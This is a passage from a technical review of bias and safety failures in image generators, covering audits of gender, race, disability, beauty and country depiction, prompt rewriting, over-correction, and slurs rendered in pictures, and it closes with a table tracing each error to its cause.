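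The software labelled 96.4% of the people as white. It labelled 38 people in OpenAI's pictures as Black, and nobody in Google's 1,600. The racial labels don't reflect all the variety in skin tone. Many people in Google's pictures had medium skin tones, though make-up and warm lighting may account for part of that.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared pictures of workers from four generations of Stable Diffusion with the American workforce. The study used 8,000 pictures, 100 for each of 20 occupations from each model. On average, the models under-represented women by 20 to 46 percentage points. Men make up 52% of scientists in the workforce figures, but 82% to 99% of the generated scientists were men. The bias grew from version 1.5 to SDXL, then partly receded in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, so developers cannot count on a new version to fix it.

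These audits rely on software to count. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared such automatic measures with people's ratings of bias in pictures from five models and found only partial agreement. Automatic counts make large audits practical, but a developer should have people check a sample before treating a better score as progress.

### How models draw the groups and places that users name

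A model can draw the group a user asks for but still stereotype it. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) tested this for disability with a benchmark, INCLUDE-BENCH. The study gave each of 17 models 352 prompts, such as "Photo of a disabled person reading a book", and generated 20 pictures per prompt, for a total of 119,680.

When the prompt mentioned a disabled person without further detail, the models mostly drew someone in a wheelchair. Older white women appeared about 11 times as often when the prompt said "disabled" as when it mentioned no disability, and young white women about a third as often. Many pictures of blind people showed blindfolds. Women appeared mainly at home or in caring roles, and men more often in public places.

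A picture can't show most disabilities without some visual cue, but the models use too few cues and attach them to too narrow a range of people. The exact ratios are uncertain because a vision-language model labeled age, race and gender, and no disabled people checked the results.

In the study, CLIP rated pictures with wheelchairs or blindfolds as the closest matches to the prompts and gave less stereotyped scenes lower scores. A developer who filters training data by keeping only the images with the highest CLIP scores may therefore favour the stereotypes.

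In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) used three automatic measures to score the attractiveness of 51,300 faces made by 27 image generators. The prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic and national labels with two sexes and eight occupations, and never mentioned looks. The highest-scoring group differed between measures, but Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces scored lowest on all three.

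Such software might itself be biased toward White faces, so Alvero and colleagues also ran it on photographs of real people. On the two main measures, the gap between White and Black faces was 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations in the photographs, but 0.61 and 0.74 in the generated pictures. The software's bias therefore cannot explain the whole gap in the generated pictures.

People also rated a sample of the faces. For all 23 generators with enough ratings, they found the generated faces more attractive than the photographs. For Midjourney, the automatic measures misleadingly showed this gap shrinking between versions 6 and 8, while in human ratings it grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale.

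These flattering pictures can affect how people judge real job candidates. In an experiment with 570 Americans, participants who had seen especially attractive AI-generated faces rated real candidates as less trustworthy and less hireable, and selected fewer of them for interviews. Retouched photographs had no such effect. A plausible cause of the flattery is that developers often tune models on pictures that people like, but the 27 systems differ in too many ways to confirm this from the audit.

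*GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined how image generators depict different countries. It used four open models to generate 160,000 pictures of ten everyday things in 16 countries, with prompts such as "a photo of a car in Nigeria". A vision-language model rated the wealth and upkeep shown in each picture, scoring India, Nigeria and Colombia lowest and the United States, Britain and Japan highest. The road was dirt or gravel in 77% of the Nigerian car pictures and paved in 85% of the American ones.

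People from most of the countries rated a sample of the pictures, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the model's. The team could not find raters in Nigeria or Turkey, so nobody checked the model's ratings for those two countries, one of which had some of the worst results. The study also did not compare the pictures with real streets, so the lack of variety within a country is clearer evidence of a fault than the differences between countries. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures, for example, 99% of Egyptian houses were stone.

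*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) compared pictures from five models and found that when a prompt named no country, the results most resembled those for the United States. The training data is a likely source, since Girrbach and colleagues found that captions in LAION-400M disproportionately mention industrialised and English-speaking countries.

### Stereotypes added before the model starts drawing

Many services rewrite a user's prompt before passing it to the image generator, partly to make the results more diverse. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues found in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) that this rewriting can introduce new stereotypes. They wrote 280 prompts about everyday situations, such as "a living room", and repeated them for 31 combinations of language and country. They sent all 8,960 prompts to DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5,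 and collected the rewritten versions.

The systems added the fewest distinctive details for the United States. For Switzerland and Finland, a few words such as "snow" and "chalet" appeared in most of the prompts, whatever the subject. The systems added pyramids and sphinxes for Egypt, and sombreros and mariachi bands for Mexico.

To check whether the rewriting changed the pictures, the researchers took the original prompts for four English-speaking settings and GPT Image 1.5's rewritten versions, and gave both to two open models that do no rewriting. The Australian pictures typically showed kangaroos only with the rewritten prompts. For India, the original prompts also produced some clichés, so removing the rewriting would solve only part of the problem. This comparison isolates the effect of rewriting well but covers few countries.

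The text encoder can add assumptions in a similar way. In some recent generators, it is a language model that follows instructions, including a fixed "system prompt" on how to interpret each request. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), Park, An and colleagues tested eight generators with 1,024 prompts and ten pictures per prompt. The four with such a language model produced more skewed pictures than the four without, though the models also differed in other respects.

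A better test changes only the system prompt. Removing that prompt weakened the association with gender in the encoder's output but made Qwen-Image's pictures only slightly more varied. Park and colleagues got better results by having the language model write a new instruction for each request that asked for variety only in what the user had not specified.

### Diversity that contradicts the prompt

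Over-correction occurs when a system adds diversity that the prompt rules out, as Gemini did with its soldiers of 1943. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivBench, a benchmark that measures both over-correction and too little diversity where the prompt allows it. Of its 60 subjects, 20 could be anyone, such as a farmer; 20 have a fixed gender, such as a pope; and 20 have a fixed race, such as a samurai. Nine models drew each subject 100 times.

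The benchmark gives each model two scores. The first is the share of the groups the model drew that fit the subject, which falls when the model over-corrects. The second is the share of all the fitting groups that the model drew, which falls when the people in its images look alike. Nearly all the models did well on the first score but many did badly on the second, so too little diversity was a far more common fault than too much.

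Adobe's Firefly was the exception. It drew the widest range of people, but it also varied gender or race when the subject of the prompt had fixed them. It still had the best combined score because DivBench weights too little and too much variety equally. A company that fears a scandal like Gemini's might weight them differently. The choice of subjects is also debatable, since the list of subjects with a fixed race includes "olympic medal winner", which looks like a mistake.

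The researchers then tried several corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering pictures at random towards different groups increased diversity but ignored the context. The best method used a language model to identify which attributes the subject left open and add only those to the prompt. It improved both scores, so a developer can make pictures more diverse without making them historically false.

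Methods that work inside the model can over-correct too. *FairImagen* (2025) proposes one such method and reports that it, like a prompt-based method, drew more women for historically male roles. Measuring such errors at scale is difficult because nobody has reliable population figures for every activity in every period. *Synthetic History* (2025) used a language model's estimates instead, and acknowledges that they are coarse and reflect that model's biases.

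### Offensive words inside pictures

Early image generators could rarely spell, but current ones can draw legible text, including slurs. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues prompted four models for pictures containing offensive words and tested three ways of detecting the results. An earlier version of the study, by Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), also included a fifth model, Infinity.

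| Model | Detector for unsafe scenes | Stable Diffusion's safety checker | Text read out, then checked by Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14.0% | 33.2% | 76.4% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| FLUX | 16.2% | 46.5% | 90.8% |
| SDXL | 6.6% | 27.5% | 49.7% |
| Infinity | 9.7% | 31.2% | 64.8% |

The first two detectors look for things such as naked bodies and wounds, so they miss a slur written on a birthday cake. The safety checker did somewhat better because it is based on CLIP, which learned some connections between written words and their meanings.

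Reading the words in an image first works much better but still misses many offensive ones. Detoxify recognised every offensive word in the prompts, so the misses came from the images. Generators often misspell a word slightly, which is enough for the software to miss it even though a person can still read it. Some words are also offensive only beside a particular image, which a text classifier can't detect because it processes only the text.

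The same weakness affects the filtering of training data. A photograph of abusive graffiti can pass an image filter, and its caption may not repeat the words. Even removing all such photographs might not solve the problem, because a model that has learned to draw letters can probably combine them into words that were not in its training data.

Kumar and colleagues found that existing remedies damaged harmless lettering as well as offensive lettering. Retraining CLIP with SafeCLIP, which had reduced unsafe scenes in the *No Safe Dose* experiments, garbled harmless words almost as much as offensive ones. Their own remedy fine-tunes only the layers that draw text, using pairs of images that differ in a single word. The change stays in the model when a developer publishes the weights.

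### Tracing an error to its cause

The same error can have several causes, and treating the wrong one wastes a training run. Training captions are one cause that is easy to overlook. In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) measured variety in 720,000 pictures from 12 models and found, for instance, that 98% of the cookies were round. They identified vague training captions as a key reason for the lack of variety. If round cookies are captioned just "cookie" and only unusual ones have their shape described, the model learns that "cookie" means a round cookie.

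A developer should start with the quickest checks. Comparing the user's prompt with the one the generator received takes minutes, and running saved versions of the model takes hours. Checks that require training new models can wait until the others have failed to explain the error.

| Error seen | Likely cause | Check that would confirm it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pictures of a particular kind, such as drawings | Missed item: the filter doesn't recognise that kind | Search the filtered data for the images most similar to a lawful example | Retrain the filter on what it missed, filter again and retrain the model |
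| Offensive words in pictures | Missed item, or composition from single letters | Read the text out of the training images and check it | Add text reading to the data filter and the output check; fine-tune the layers that draw text |
| A plain word always produces the same gender or shape | Caption: it mentions only the exceptions | Count the attribute among images whose captions resemble the prompt | Rewrite the captions to describe typical cases too |
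| A group rarely appears, or a country always looks poor | Distribution: the data was skewed, or a filter skewed it | Count the group or setting before and after each filter | Correct the filter, reweight, or add varied images |
| Harmful scenes that no training image shows | Composition: the model combines harmless parts | Remove everything that any of several classifiers flags, retrain a small model and see whether the scenes persist | Check prompts and outputs; before releasing weights, consider removing one of the parts from the data |
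| Assumptions or unsafe meanings that the user's words don't contain | Text encoder, or its system prompt | Remove the system prompt; then train small models that differ only in the encoder | Change the system prompt, or choose a safer encoder before the main training |
| More unsafe pictures, or more flattering faces, than in an earlier version | Later training: fine-tuning or a speed-up | Run the same prompts on versions saved before and after each stage | Change or drop that stage, then test again |
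| Diversity that contradicts the prompt, or the same national clichés everywhere | Prompt fix: a rule or rewriting step added them | Generate pictures from both the original and the rewritten prompt with rewriting off | Let the rule change only what the prompt leaves open, and test it on historical and everyday prompts |
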